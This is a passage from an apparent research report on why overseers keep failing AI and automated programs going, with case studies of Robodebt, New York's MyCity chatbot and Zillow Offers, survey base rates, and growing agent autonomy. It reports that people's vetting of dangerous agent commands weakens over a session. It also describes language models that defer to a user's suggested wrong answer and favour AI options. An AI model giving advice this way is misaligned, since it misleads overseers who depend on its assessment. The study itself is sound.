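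Tudge's conduct shows self-justification most clearly. He did not choose the scheme, which started before he took office in February 2016, but he had praised it enthusiastically in public. Although the Royal Commission accepted that he wanted to improve it in 2017, it found that a large part of his motive was to "save face" for himself and the government. His public praise seems to have given him a reason to defend the scheme, much as choosing it would have.

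Fear and concealment explain more of what happened inside the departments. The Royal Commission inferred that the chief lawyer at Human Services did not recommend independent advice in 2017 because she knew her superiors did not want it. In 2018, Leon asked her more than once whether the program was lawful, and the lawyer assured her that it was. The Royal Commission noted that proper advice then would have raised the question of why she had not given it the year before. This gave her a reason to stay silent whether or not she cared about the scheme itself.

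These are the Royal Commission's conclusions about motive, and some of the people concerned disputed them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that neither Campbell nor the chief lawyer had engaged in corrupt conduct. Some of the criticism is compatible with that finding, because an official can fail to pass on bad news without being corrupt. But the finding shows how hard it is to establish why someone kept a program going, even with thousands of documents and sworn testimony.

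At least four people served as minister responsible for Human Services during the scheme. If it had continued mainly because the person who launched it wanted to justify that decision, one of the later ministers should have been more willing to stop it. Michael Keenan, who took over in December 2017, had no part in the launch. Yet in June 2018 he approved a proposal to prevent some people with debts from leaving the country, adding, "We can go harder with this measure."

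Keenan's decision is weak evidence against rotation, because his department had told him that the legal basis was "sound" and that the Ombudsman had endorsed the scheme's accuracy. In experiments on successors, newcomers read the same bad results as the people they replaced, whereas Keenan mostly had the department's account of the results. The Royal Commission still held that he had failed in his duty to make sure that the scheme was lawful. Richard Mulgan (2024), in *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, puts major responsibility on the legal chiefs who did not pass on their staff's doubts and the senior officials who did not press them. Their silence allowed ministers to keep saying that the scheme was legal.

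Leon replaced Campbell as head of Human Services in September 2017, and Campbell moved to lead Social Services, the department responsible for the law that the scheme was breaking. When the law firm's draft advice arrived there in 2018, an official who wanted to act on it would have had to take it to Campbell, who had overseen the scheme. The Royal Commission suggested that this may be why one official did nothing with the advice for months. Moving an overseer may do little good if the people who discover the program's faults then have to report to her.

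Leon had no stake in the scheme's launch, but she took on some of the department's habits before she helped to end it. In a passage quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, the Royal Commission rejected part of Robert's claim to have acted promptly and said that Leon was the first to take steps to stop the scheme. She did so two years after her appointment, when two court cases were under way. She had also pressed the Ombudsman to remove his comments on legality. The Royal Commission did not accuse her of bad faith over the delays and thought they might reflect a culture that discouraged bad news.

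Concealment best explains why the scheme survived so many changes of minister. The savings target gave officials a reason to conceal the truth, and Tudge's public support for the scheme made admitting it more embarrassing. The officials who briefed each new minister were still under these pressures.

### New York's chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules and services. Most accounts date the launch to October, but the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025) gives September. In March 2024, journalists showed that the chatbot was giving advice that could have led business owners to break the law. Mayor Eric Adams kept it online and argued that it would improve.

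The chatbot was cheap and such tools were getting better quickly, so he had some reason for hope. But staff could have taken it offline, tested new versions privately on a few hundred questions about the law, and put it back online once it answered them correctly.

The Office of Technology and Innovation, which ran the chatbot, says it fixed some problems. It also added a notice that the tool was in beta testing and might give wrong answers. In March 2025, a year after the reports of unlawful advice, it expanded the chatbot from a tool for business owners to one that also covered material from 311, the city's general information service. Wrong answers could now also mislead people who asked about rubbish collection or cash assistance.

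Whether that expansion was escalation depends on how accurate the chatbot had become by then, and the public evidence on this is poor. When auditors later asked about safety testing, the agency provided a one-page summary of a test from 2023. In their own trials in 2025, the auditors found refusals and inconsistencies rather than unlawful advice. For example, the chatbot said it had no information about business waste, then gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. It also sometimes responded differently when a question used "nyc" instead of "NYC". The chatbot may have become less dangerous since 2024 while remaining unreliable.

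The agency and the auditors also disagreed about what users thought. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 but gave only 70 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, 50 of them negative. The New York City Comptroller reported this as 71% negative feedback. The agency said negative feedback was around 2.25% of all responses, which is roughly 50 divided by 2,200.

Neither percentage measures accuracy. The agency counted everyone who gave no rating as satisfied, while the auditors' figure may understate satisfaction because annoyed users are probably more likely to leave a rating. A user who believes a confident but false answer might also give it a thumbs up. Testing the chatbot on questions with known answers would have been much more informative than either count.

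The agency claimed more than 95% accuracy, which would have given an overseer who saw only that figure little reason to worry. The auditors objected that the agency had divided by the number of answers it recorded instead of the number of questions people asked. Dividing by questions, they calculated a range of 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025, and even that range left out answers the agency had marked as having "Room for Improvement".

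Officials told the auditors that they had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta testing. A trial normally ends with a decision about whether the tool is good enough. If the trial never ends, nobody has to make that decision, and officials can treat each new error as something the public was warned to expect. The agency could have kept the beta label but set an end date and a required score, which would have given somebody a reason to stop the program.

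### The chatbot and the portal

The chatbot cost about half a million dollars. It was a small part of MyCity, a website that Adams had promised during his 2021 campaign as a single place to apply for city services. New York Focus' *How Eric Adams's MyCity Portal Became a $100 Million Question Mark* (2025) calls the portal a "legacy project". By October 2025, the city had spent more than $100 million on the portal, and the agency had requested about $81 million more.

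The city had spent only about half a million dollars on the chatbot and could remove it without closing the portal. Press accounts that mention the chatbot's errors alongside the $100 million can make the sunk cost look much larger. If Adams was reluctant to withdraw the chatbot, his promises about the wider project are a more likely cause than the money spent on it.

The portal itself is a more likely case of escalation. After four years, users still could not apply for all city benefits with one form, and several sections described as new mostly sent them to older websites. The auditors recommended a review of whether to continue, change or end the project. The agency disagreed with this and the six other recommendations. It had also asked for money for a "digital wallet" in two successive budgets, although it told the auditors that it had found no case for spending public money on one.

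Still, the audit does not prove that the next $81 million would have been wasted. The agency said that most of it would maintain existing functions and connect more systems. The childcare section had replaced a paper process and received about 140,000 applications, and closing the whole portal would have meant paying to replace that service. A fresh assessment would have to separate the useful childcare section from the parts that did little, which the continue-or-end review could have done.

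Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration removed the chatbot in early February 2026. He had not launched or defended it, so the removal is consistent with rotation working, but several other things changed at nearly the same time. Mamdani came from a different wing of the Democratic Party than Adams, the city faced a budget gap, and the Comptroller had published the audit on 30 December 2025. Any of these could have led to the decision, and the budget gap or the audit might have led Adams to make it too.

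The budget gap is an unconvincing reason by itself for shutting down the chatbot, because the savings were small and the city could not recover what it had spent building it. The gap may have mattered more as a political argument.

The agency's officials had already become more open to a review before Mamdani took office. In their December response, they rejected the recommendation to consider ending MyCity but said they would welcome a review of how it fitted the "new administration priorities". The same people were defending the same program, so a change in what their superiors wanted may have influenced them more than any new judgement of the evidence. One sentence in an official letter isn't enough to establish that, but it is consistent with the possibility that new instructions can have some of the same effect as replacing the overseer.

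Removing the chatbot did not fix the city's oversight of its other AI systems. In August 2026, City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* reported that the city had only partly carried out recommendations the state comptroller made in 2023. A mayor can cancel an embarrassing tool in a day, but the next tool will get the same weak reviews unless the city also changes its procedures.

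### Zillow closes its home-buying business

In 2018, Zillow, best known for its property listings, started Zillow Offers, which bought homes directly from their owners, renovated them and resold them. Profits depended on accurate price forecasts, because Zillow had to make an offer months before it knew what a buyer would pay.

Spencer Rascoff was chief executive when Zillow Offers began. In February 2019, he handed over to Rich Barton, a co-founder who had been executive chairman. Clark (2019), in *Zillow CEO Rascoff Steps Down so Barton Can Lead Moonshot Effort*, linked the change to the company's ambitious plan to buy homes and provide mortgages. Barton told Inman (2019) more modestly that they had "decided to rotate seats a bit". He had chaired the company when Zillow Offers started and led it through most of the expansion, so he was not an outsider brought in to fix a predecessor's mistake.

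Barton himself stopped the program. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 but sold only 3,032. In October, Zillow paused purchases until the end of the year and blamed a shortage of workers and supplies for renovations. About two weeks later, on 2 November, it announced that it would close the business and cut a quarter of its staff. Barton now gave a different reason, that house prices had been far harder to forecast than the company had expected.

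Zillow (2021) announced that it had reduced the recorded value of its homes by about $304 million, or roughly $31,000 for each home it bought in the third quarter, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had not yet bought but had presumably agreed to buy. Press reports give larger third-quarter losses for Zillow Offers, partly because they include more than the fall in the homes' value.

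The losses were hard to deny because Zillow owned the homes and would soon find out what buyers would pay for them. An offer below what the company paid is harder to dispute than evidence that a chatbot isn't useful. Zillow also had to publish its results every quarter, so executives could not wait years for an inquiry to find the problem. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) noted that the company was already reported to be offering about 7,000 homes to large investors for roughly $2.8 billion.

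Zillow still held $3.2 billion in cash and investments when it closed Zillow Offers, but Fortune (2021) reported that Barton said continuing might put the whole company at risk. Zillow's listings business was profitable and was not the source of the trouble, and Zillow Offers had served only a small share of the company's customers. Barton could present the closure as protecting the company he had founded, which may have made it easier for him to admit that the forecasts had failed.

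Zillow closed its program quickly, but it may have escalated its commitment before then. In a quarter when the market was slowing, it bought three times as many homes as it sold. Executives may have ignored warnings over the summer, or there may have been no warning in the forecasts. The company's explanation also changed between October and November. Executives could have discovered the forecasting problem during the pause or known about it already, and no public inquiry has examined their emails to find out.

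The closure also doesn't prove that stopping was right, because nobody knows how Zillow Offers would have done with better forecasts or fewer purchases. Barton's decision does show that the person responsible for an expansion can end it without being replaced, at least when the losses are large, visible and borne by his own company.

### Who pays for the errors

The clearest difference between Zillow and the two public programs is where the costs of a mistake appeared. The table compares them.

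| | Robodebt | MyCity chatbot | Zillow Offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid for an error | The person who received a false debt | The business owner who followed bad advice | Zillow |
| How it appeared in the overseer's figures | Often as money recovered | Usually nowhere | As a home worth less than its price |
| Who ended the program | A minister who had inherited it, after two court cases | A new mayor | The chief executive who had expanded it |
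| Time from public trouble to the decision to end it | Nearly three years | Nearly two years | About two weeks |

Robodebt had the most misleading accounts of the three. When someone paid a false debt, it looked like a saving, so the scheme could appear more successful as it made more mistakes. AAP reports that the scheme wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. The government recorded the losses in its own accounts only after lawyers forced it to confront them. The city would rarely have learned that an owner had followed the chatbot's bad advice.

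Officials in the two public programs could also choose the measure by which others judged them. Human Services counted letters that ended in a debt, and New York's technology agency calculated accuracy from the answers it had recorded. Zillow also made its own estimates, but later sales would test them. An overseer of an AI program could get a similar test by having an outsider check a random sample of the program's decisions against the facts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made a related recommendation, that Australia consider a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

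These comparisons suggest causes to look for, but three cases can't show how much each cause matters. Zillow was a private company selling houses and the other two were public services, so the cases differed in much more than how visible the losses were. The evidence is also uneven, because investigators questioned Robodebt officials under oath and read their messages, whereas most of what the public knows about Barton's motives comes from Barton. A similar inquiry into Zillow might have found a delay closer to two years than two weeks.

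Robodebt may also be an unusual failure. Whiteford (2021) argues that it differs in important ways from the policy failures studied by earlier researchers, and cites evidence that the government ignored signs of its illegality as early as 2017. Most disappointing AI programs are probably lawful, and their overseers have the harder task of judging whether poor results will improve. Because Robodebt involved deception, it is a poor guide to how an honest board would treat mixed evidence, though it is still a good warning about briefings.

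### The failures that people hear about

Robodebt and the chatbot are well known because they went badly. Suppose 100 public programs have poor early results, and overseers continue 80 of them and stop 20. Of the 80, half recover and half fail, and two of the failures cause enough harm to prompt inquiries. Both inquiry reports will describe overseers who heard warnings and continued. Someone who read only those reports might conclude that continuing is nearly always a mistake, although half of the continued programs in this example recovered.

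The reports would look much the same even if continuing had worked nine times in ten, because investigators rarely ask why an overseer persisted with a system that later became reliable, even if staff had complained about it in its first year. They also seldom study programs that an overseer cancelled early, and nobody can observe whether those would have recovered. The number of ignored warnings in a failed program is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many warnings successful programs received.

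Hindsight can make warnings look clearer than they were. Investigators who know that a scheme was unlawful can pick out the one critical memo from thousands of routine ones, but the minister had to judge it among all the others. That difficulty is a weak excuse for Robodebt, where lawyers gave clear advice and officials hid it, but a stronger one for a tool like the chatbot, whose early errors might have been temporary.

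Researchers could reduce these biases by choosing programs before anyone knows how they will turn out. They could list every AI system a government is using on a given date, then record each warning and expansion decision over the next five years. The list would include programs that recovered after a bad start and programs that were quietly switched off.

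## How often organisations stop or extend their AI systems

For now, surveys are the main source of base rates for how often organisations stop or extend their AI systems. The most commonly repeated figure is that 42% of companies abandoned most of their AI initiatives in 2025, up from 17% in 2024, but those years are wrong. Unlike most of the evidence on escalation, the figure concerns AI, but it covers pilots rather than systems in use.

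### Where the 42% comes from

The 42% figure comes from S&P Global, a company that sells market research. It is based on an online survey of 1,006 mid-level and senior staff at organisations in North America and Europe, conducted in October and November 2024 (S&P Global, *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results*, 2025). The 17% figure comes from a survey of 1,001 people a year earlier, so the two figures describe late 2024 and late 2023. In June 2025, however, Lazzaro wrote in *‘AI fatigue’ is settling in as companies’ proofs of concept increasingly fail* that the share had reached 42% "so far this year". S&P Global had named the newer survey "Use Cases 2025", which may have caused the confusion. Johnston had already reported the 42% figure on 13 January 2025 in *Generative AI experiences rapid adoption, but with mixed outcomes*, a text that S&P Global licensed to the chipmaker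 AMD.

Survey respondents estimated what percentage of their organisation's AI proofs of concept (small trials of an idea) it abandoned before production. The average estimate was 46%, and for 42% of organisations it was more than half. That 42% would include an organisation that dropped both of its two trials, but not one that dropped 49 out of 100. The question did not cover systems already in daily use, so a hospital's vote on whether to keep using its triage tool would not affect these figures.

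Dropping a trial is often the right decision, because trials are meant to show cheaply whether an idea works. S&P Global attributes the increase to pressure to deliver projects quickly. But the share of organisations using generative AI rose from 41% to 60% between the two surveys, and many may therefore have been trying more ideas.

### Shutting down systems in use

S&P Global's next survey covered AI projects from the previous 12 months, including some that had gone into use. Across all industries, respondents classed 26% as terminated. S&P Global (2026) reports a share of 34% for energy and utilities, including 9% that companies shut down after deployment. Another 37% of the sector's projects were operating and delivering value.

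If those percentages refer to the same projects, the other 29% were either still in development or running without clear value. Companies had already shut down between 12% and 20% of the systems they deployed, depending on how many of that 29% were running. The unclear 29% may matter more for escalation than the closures. *Agentic AI Use Cases* (Hanselman and Johnston, 2026) reports that many initiatives in the wider survey remained in limited deployment and that organisations had trouble measuring returns consistently. Without consistent measurements, an overseer has no good evidence for stopping a program or for expanding it.

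Sinch, which sells communications software, reports a much higher figure in *Production is where the real story starts* (2026). Among organisations that had put an AI agent for customer communications into use, 74% had shut one down or rolled it back because of a governance failure. About 31% blamed leaks of personal or other data, 21% blamed false answers or a risk to the brand, and 17% had no adequate record of what the agent had done. *New Sinch Data Reveals 74% of Enterprises Have Rolled Back AI Agents* (Carey, 2026) gives the sample as 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries.

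The question was whether a rollback had ever happened, so organisations with more agents had more chances to say yes. If each agent independently had a 20% chance of a rollback, an organisation with one agent would say yes 20% of the time, and one with six agents 74% of the time. A rollback also may not end the program, because the organisation can return to an earlier version and keep running it.

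The figure was even higher, at 81%, among organisations that described their safeguards as fully mature. Sinch thinks these organisations have better monitoring and so find failures that others miss. They may also have more agents, or have improved their safeguards because of an earlier rollback. If Sinch is right, a low shutdown rate can mean that failures are going unnoticed.

Jitterbit (2026), which sells automation software, found that only 2.5% of organisations reported project failure or a negative return. Its respondents had 28 agents on average and expected to have 40 by the end of the year. This figure and Sinch's 74% can both be true, because an organisation can withdraw one faulty agent while making money from its others. Both companies also have a commercial interest in their results, since alarming figures can help Sinch sell reliable infrastructure and reassuring ones can help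 Jitterbit sell automation.

Gartner (2026), which sells business advice, predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps they discover only after something goes wrong. Demoting an agent means reducing its autonomy without ending the program.

### Reasons and delays

Organisations can stop an AI program for reasons other than bad results, so a shutdown doesn't show that an overseer responded to poor performance. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, reviewed earlier work and collected cases from an incident database and a survey of practitioners. They group the reasons for abandoning AI systems into ethical concerns, feedback from the people involved, development problems, organisational changes, limited resources and legal concerns. Several of these could end a program that works well. A hospital might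 drop an accurate triage tool because a new director has other priorities, or because the only person who could maintain it has left.

The time it takes to stop also varies widely. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 algorithms that critics wanted withdrawn. Organisations had abandoned 24 of them, usually after deployment, and were still using the rest. Some stopped within hours of discovering the harm, while others took years. Arkansas introduced an algorithm that cut home-care hours for many people with disabilities, and kept it for about three years until a state court invalidated it. The researchers chose contested cases with plenty of public documentation, so 24 out of 40 can't be read as a general stopping rate.

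Sneider (2026), citing the firm Pertama Partners, reports that organisations spent a median of 11 months and $4.2 million on projects before abandoning them. The figure is second-hand, and it appears to count from the start of a project, whereas escalation can begin only once there is evidence of failure. A project that did well for ten months and closed a month after its first bad audit would count as 11 months, the same as one that looked hopeless from the start and ran for 11 months. The median also leaves out failing projects that are still running, which are the most likely cases of escalation.

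### Why a stopping rate does not measure escalation

Suppose three hospital groups each have 100 AI programs with disappointing results. An independent panel with all the current information judges which programs each group should end.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs the panel would end | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Programs the group ended | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Ended, although the panel would continue them | 0 | 30 | 0 |
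| Continued, although the panel would end them | 0 | 30 | 0 |

To measure escalation, researchers need to know how many of the continued programs were failing, and the surveys' stopping rates don't include that. Groups A and B have the same stopping rate, but B continued 30 of its 40 failing programs and stopped 30 that deserved to continue. Group C stopped far fewer programs than A but judged its programs just as well. Keil and colleagues came closer to measuring escalation by asking software auditors about continued projects that the auditors would have stopped or redirected.

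Researchers could estimate how many continued programs should have been stopped by asking outsiders to judge a random sample of them, using only the information available when the overseer decided. It is harder to find out how many stopped programs would have succeeded. If some hospitals drop a triage tool that others keep, results from the hospitals that keep it give a rough idea of what the others gave up. But the tool probably works best at the hospitals that keep it. A hospital group could get a fairer comparison by randomly choosing which borderline programs continue for another six months, provided none endangers patients.

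Surveys about expansion also do not show how often organisations escalate their commitment to failing AI programs. BCG (2026), a consultancy that sells advice on AI, surveyed 2,360 people, including 640 chief executives. It reports that 94% of the chief executives would keep investing in AI at current or higher levels even if it did not pay off within a year. This result concerns AI in general, not a particular failing program, and an investment that makes no profit in a year can still be a good long-term one.

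In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, the share of respondents whose organisations were scaling AI across the enterprise rose from 38% to 44% in a year, while the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at about 37% (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). These totals don't show whether the organisations that expanded were the ones that saw no effect on profit, or how long an effect should take to appear, so they don't establish that companies are expanding programs that don't pay.

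Official statistics come from agencies that don't sell AI, but they usually measure how many firms use it at a given time, not how many have started or stopped. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, estimates that 18% of American firms were using AI in a business function around the end of 2025, with 22% expected within six months. That increase could mean four firms in every 100 start using AI and none stop, or ten start and six stop.

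### Giving AI agents more autonomy

People can also expand an AI system's role by letting it do more without asking, and usage records as well as surveys cover this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) includes data on Claude Code, a programming agent that Anthropic sells. At the time of the study, the agent asked permission before each action by default, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of them, compared with over 40% for users who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

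These users work directly with the agent, so they are more like the triage nurse than the hospital board. The data show that autonomy can grow through many small choices that nobody reviews as an expansion, but they are not evidence of escalation because they don't show that the agent was failing.

One explanation is that the agent earned this trust. Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for moments when they need to step in. When Anthropic's own staff used the agent, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

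The other explanation is that standards drift. Checking is tedious, and after enough uneventful sessions people may stop whether or not the agent has improved. The extra interruptions don't rule this out. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one, but someone who has turned on automatic approval has to interrupt, so some interruptions may replace refusals. In 17% of cases, people interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

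The mix of users may also have changed with experience. Anthropic counted only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and published the results five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent probably never used it that much, so automatic approval could become more common with experience even if no individual user grew more trusting.

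Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides more direct evidence of drift. It announced an automated check to replace most permission requests, so the company had a commercial reason to show that human approval works badly. It reports that users approve 97% of requests. Like a stopping rate, this figure doesn't show whether people decided well, because approving 97% would be right if the other 3% were the only dangerous requests.

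Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers avoids that problem. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more requests. A run of harmless requests gave testers some reason to relax, but they could still have read the dangerous command.

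The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. The decline also happened within a single session, so it may reflect tiredness that would pass overnight rather than a lasting drop in standards. If careless testers clicked through more requests, they may also have made up a disproportionate share of those who saw the dangerous command late.

Planted errors measure how carefully people check, but people can reasonably check less as a tool improves. The number of errors that remain after people have checked matters more. Suppose the triage tool gives 4% of patients the wrong score and nurses catch 80% of these errors, so 0.8% of patients keep a wrong score. A year later, the nurses catch only half. If the tool's error rate has fallen to 1%, only 0.5% of patients keep a wrong score, and the nurses' trust is justified. If it has fallen only to 3%,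 1.5% of patients keep a wrong score, nearly twice as many as before.

A hospital could find the tool's error rate by having specialists rescore a random sample of past cases. It could measure the nurses' vigilance by planting mistakes in practice records, following the same nurses over time so that changes in staff don't distort the result. The table shows how these and other measurements could help tell the two explanations apart.

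| What to measure | If the tool has earned trust | If standards are drifting |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that get past both the tool and the staff | Steady or falling | Rising |
| What happens before autonomy increases | Independent checks show fewer errors | No new evidence appears |
| Which tasks get more autonomy | Mainly those the tool does well | All tasks, including those it does badly |
| What happens after a serious error | Staff restrict the tool until they understand the cause | Autonomy stays the same or keeps growing |

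A single hospital may go years without a serious AI error, so a vendor with thousands of customers can more easily study how people respond to such errors.

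## AI systems as advisers on whether to continue

An overseer who doubts a program can now ask an AI system whether to continue it. A language model has no personal stake in the program and took no part in the decision to start it, so it might provide the fresh assessment that a committed officer can't. But models are trained on human writing and may pick up human errors from it, and much of their information about a program will come from the people who run it. Researchers have tested how models handle failing projects, mostly with invented companies and products. None of the experiments below asked a model to judge an AI program in use.

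### A language model in Staw's experiment

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger gave Staw's problem of the two company divisions to o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The model chose a division itself in half of the 2,000 runs and inherited a predecessor's choice in the other half. After bad results, it gave the chosen division an average of $4.65 million of the $20 million when the choice was its own and $5.18 million when it had inherited the choice. Staw's students had given more after bad results when the choice was their own. After good results, the model gave an average of $14.41 million when it had made the choice and $14.19 million when it had inherited it, which is too close to count as a difference.

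The gap after bad results is 0.54 standard deviations, which would be a respectable effect in an experiment on people. But repeated runs of one model tend to vary less than the answers of a group of students, so a gap of half a million dollars can look large when measured in standard deviations. Responsibility was also not the only difference between the two conditions. The model that had made the first choice was also told that its job depended on sound judgement, and this threat may have made it more cautious.

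The prompts also kept the names of the two divisions in Staw's experiment. Models learn from text that often describes famous psychology experiments, so o4-mini may have matched the story to Staw's, in which reinvesting is the known mistake. A question about whether to keep funding a hospital's triage tool would not contain that clue.

A second study comes closer to what an overseer would do. The model acted as a consultant to a vice-president who had made the first investment and now proposed either reinvesting in the same division or switching to the other. The table gives the paper's figures for how often the model "supported escalation".

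| Results of the first investment | Vice-president's plan | Reported support |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Reinvest | 5.6% |
| Good | Switch | 85.8% |
| Bad | Reinvest | 0% |
| Bad | Switch | 12.6% |

Barkett and colleagues conclude that the model rarely endorsed escalation, but it is unclear what they counted as support. If support means agreeing with the vice-president, the model opposed reinvesting in a successful division and favoured leaving it. If support means favouring the original division, the model backed a successful division mainly when the vice-president wanted to abandon it. The figures for successful divisions would make sense as a count of disagreements with the vice-president's plan, but then the 0% would mean that the model accepted every proposal to reinvest in a failing division. That seems unlikely, given how little the model invested in failing divisions when it decided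 alone. Still, an overseer can't tell from the study whether o4-mini would object to a bad plan.

### Two models as peers, and a role with money at stake

Some runs used pairs of models, which exchanged three rounds of messages after bad results. When one model made the decision and the other only advised, 46.2% of 249 runs ended in escalation, compared with 99.2% of 251 runs when the two decided jointly as peers. A hospital that asks several AI agents to agree on a recommendation might therefore get worse advice than from one.

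This would be a huge change from the first study, in which a responsible model never gave its failing division more than $8 million of the $20 million. The published numbers also conflict. The paper lists the consumer division's average share of the money as 46.2% in one group and 99.2% in the other, the same as the escalation rates, but as 48.7% overall. Since the groups are nearly equal in size, the overall average should be about 73%. The paper also lists about 68 expected cases of escalation per group if hierarchy made no difference, but its rates imply about 182, and 68 is roughly the number of cases without escalation. This may be a slip in the writing. But if the labels were reversed in the data, the peers would hardly ever have escalated, so the result needs repeating before anyone designs a review process around it.

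In the last study, the model played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for more than twenty years. The executive was going through a divorce, had a child's university fees to pay, feared for his job and held stock options tied to the division. Across 2,000 runs, the model gave the division an average of about $34.5 million of the $50 million available (68.95%).

The stock options make this hard to interpret as an error. An executive whose own wealth depends on a division has a selfish reason to fund it, so the model may have correctly predicted what such a person would do. In that case the company's problem would be a conflict of interest, which advice about sunk costs would not fix. Barkett and colleagues also had no comparison group. They compared the average with an even split, so we don't know how much the model would have allocated to the same division without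 the options, the divorce or the twenty years. Removing these details one at a time would show which ones mattered.

The study suggests a practical risk in giving a chatbot a role, as people often do at the start of a request. If an officer tells the model to answer as the executive who brought AI triage to the hospital, the response may be a one-sided argument for continuing the program.

### Other models, and a record of failed work

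All four studies used o4-mini, which newer models have long since surpassed, and results vary widely between models. In *Heuristics and Biases in AI Decision-Making* (2024), Llama 3.1's answer cited the $500 already spent on chips as a reason to stay at a losing casino table. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that two models stuck with goals about as much as people do, while others ranged from one extreme to the other.

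In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) found no sunk cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Mentioning an earlier investment changed how often the model chose to continue by less than two percentage points in every condition, compared with about 35 points in people. The result held whether or not the prompt named the sunk cost effect, and whether or not the scenario was familiar. But the prompts stated that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective, which left the model little to judge. A board reviewing a triage tool has to judge the prospects itself, and past spending can lead it to overestimate the chance of success.

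An AI system that investigates a program over many steps could also persist with an approach that isn't working. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested this with questions about fictional people and organisations, which models answered by searching a small set of documents. Some runs started with a record of ten failed searches, and others with an equally long record of neutral searches. Eight of nine models were less likely to switch to a productive line of search after the failed searches than after the neutral ones. The drop was between about 4 and 17 percentage points in seven of them, including 15 for Claude Opus 5, and 63.5 points in Qwen3-Next.

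These models were using up searches rather than money, and most of them still changed course most of the time. Self-justification is a poor explanation for their behavior, because describing the failed work as the model's own rather than a previous assistant's made no detectable difference. The content of the record seems to matter more than its author. If so, telling a model that it is new to the triage program would achieve little. Giving it the error reports without the long history of attempted fixes might help more, though the model could then miss a fix that had worked.

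Xiao and Yu also tested the effect of adding a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer, admitted to being unsure and asked the model to check. Accuracy fell by more than 40 points in two GPT-5.6 models, largely because their searches turned up less of the opposing evidence. Three Claude models showed no detectable loss. Telling the models to search for evidence against their leading answer helped some a lot but made one, MiniMax M2.5, less accurate. An officer who writes "I think the tool is working, can you check?" may get a worse check than one who asks how well it works, depending on which model the hospital bought.

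A different bias could arise because the program under review is itself AI. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models asked for recommendations in several fields repeatedly ranked AI options first. A model with this tendency might favour keeping an AI triage tool over returning to trained nurses even if the hospital had spent nothing on the tool. To an observer, its recommendation would look the same as one caused by escalation.

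### What a unanimous refusal can hide

Some AI systems return a decision and a set of probabilities instead of written advice, so that other software can act on them directly. One is Jev, made by TypeSafe. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave Jev a sunk cost problem from Arkes and Blumer's paper and an edited version, each with and without earlier spending. All 2,000 responses were against investing.

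In the original problem, earlier spending raised the average probability that Jev assigned to investing from 1.00% to 5.92% or 7.12%, depending on the order of the answers. In the edited version, that probability rose from 0.00% to just over 9%.

Imperatrice and colleagues point out that such shifts matter when software acts on a threshold. Suppose a hospital group uses a model like Jev to screen expansion requests, rejecting any with a probability below 5% and sending the rest to a committee. A hopeless request would reach the committee if it mentioned the money already spent, and be rejected if it didn't.

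The effect could also be larger where the decision is close. Raising the probability of investing from 1% to about 6% multiplies the odds by roughly six. If earlier spending multiplied the odds by the same factor for a borderline project, a probability of 30% would become 72%, and Jev would recommend investing. Nobody has shown that this happens, but a test of this kind can't rule it out, because Jev was almost certain to refuse the projects described in both versions of the problem.

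The refusals may not carry over to other projects, which is another reason not to rely on them too much. On a separate probability puzzle, Jev chose the right answer in all 500 responses to the well-known version and the wrong answer in all 500 responses to an edited one. Jev did still refuse to invest when the investment scenario was edited, but Imperatrice and colleagues used only one edited scenario, and asking the same question 250 times shows only how stable one answer is.

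An overseer can at least use the same method. The hospital could give its model two copies of the same file, one that mentions the $8 million and one that doesn't, and see whether the estimated chance of success changes. As with other remedies, the test should include some programs that deserve to continue.

### Whether people would take the advice

A model that gives no weight to sunk costs still won't correct an overseer who ignores its advice. Kockum (2025), in *Understanding project managers' behaviour when using artificial intelligence for project control*, interviewed 22 managers who had used AI analysis as an early warning system for their projects. Kockum explains their escalation by a "Wait Effect", in which a manager holds off instead of acting on the analysis. The thesis explains de-escalation by an "Override AI bias", as might happen if a manager cut back a project that the software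 rated as healthy. The uniqueness of the project and how well the AI could explain its analysis were among the influences on both.

Waiting is sometimes reasonable. Suppose 20 of 100 projects are in real trouble, and the software correctly flags 16 of them but also wrongly flags 16 of the other 80. Half the alarms are then false, so a manager has good reason to wait a month for more data, but probably not to still be waiting after the fourth alarm. Interviews with 22 people can suggest why managers wait, but they can't show how often managers wait or whether they would have acted sooner on a colleague's warning.

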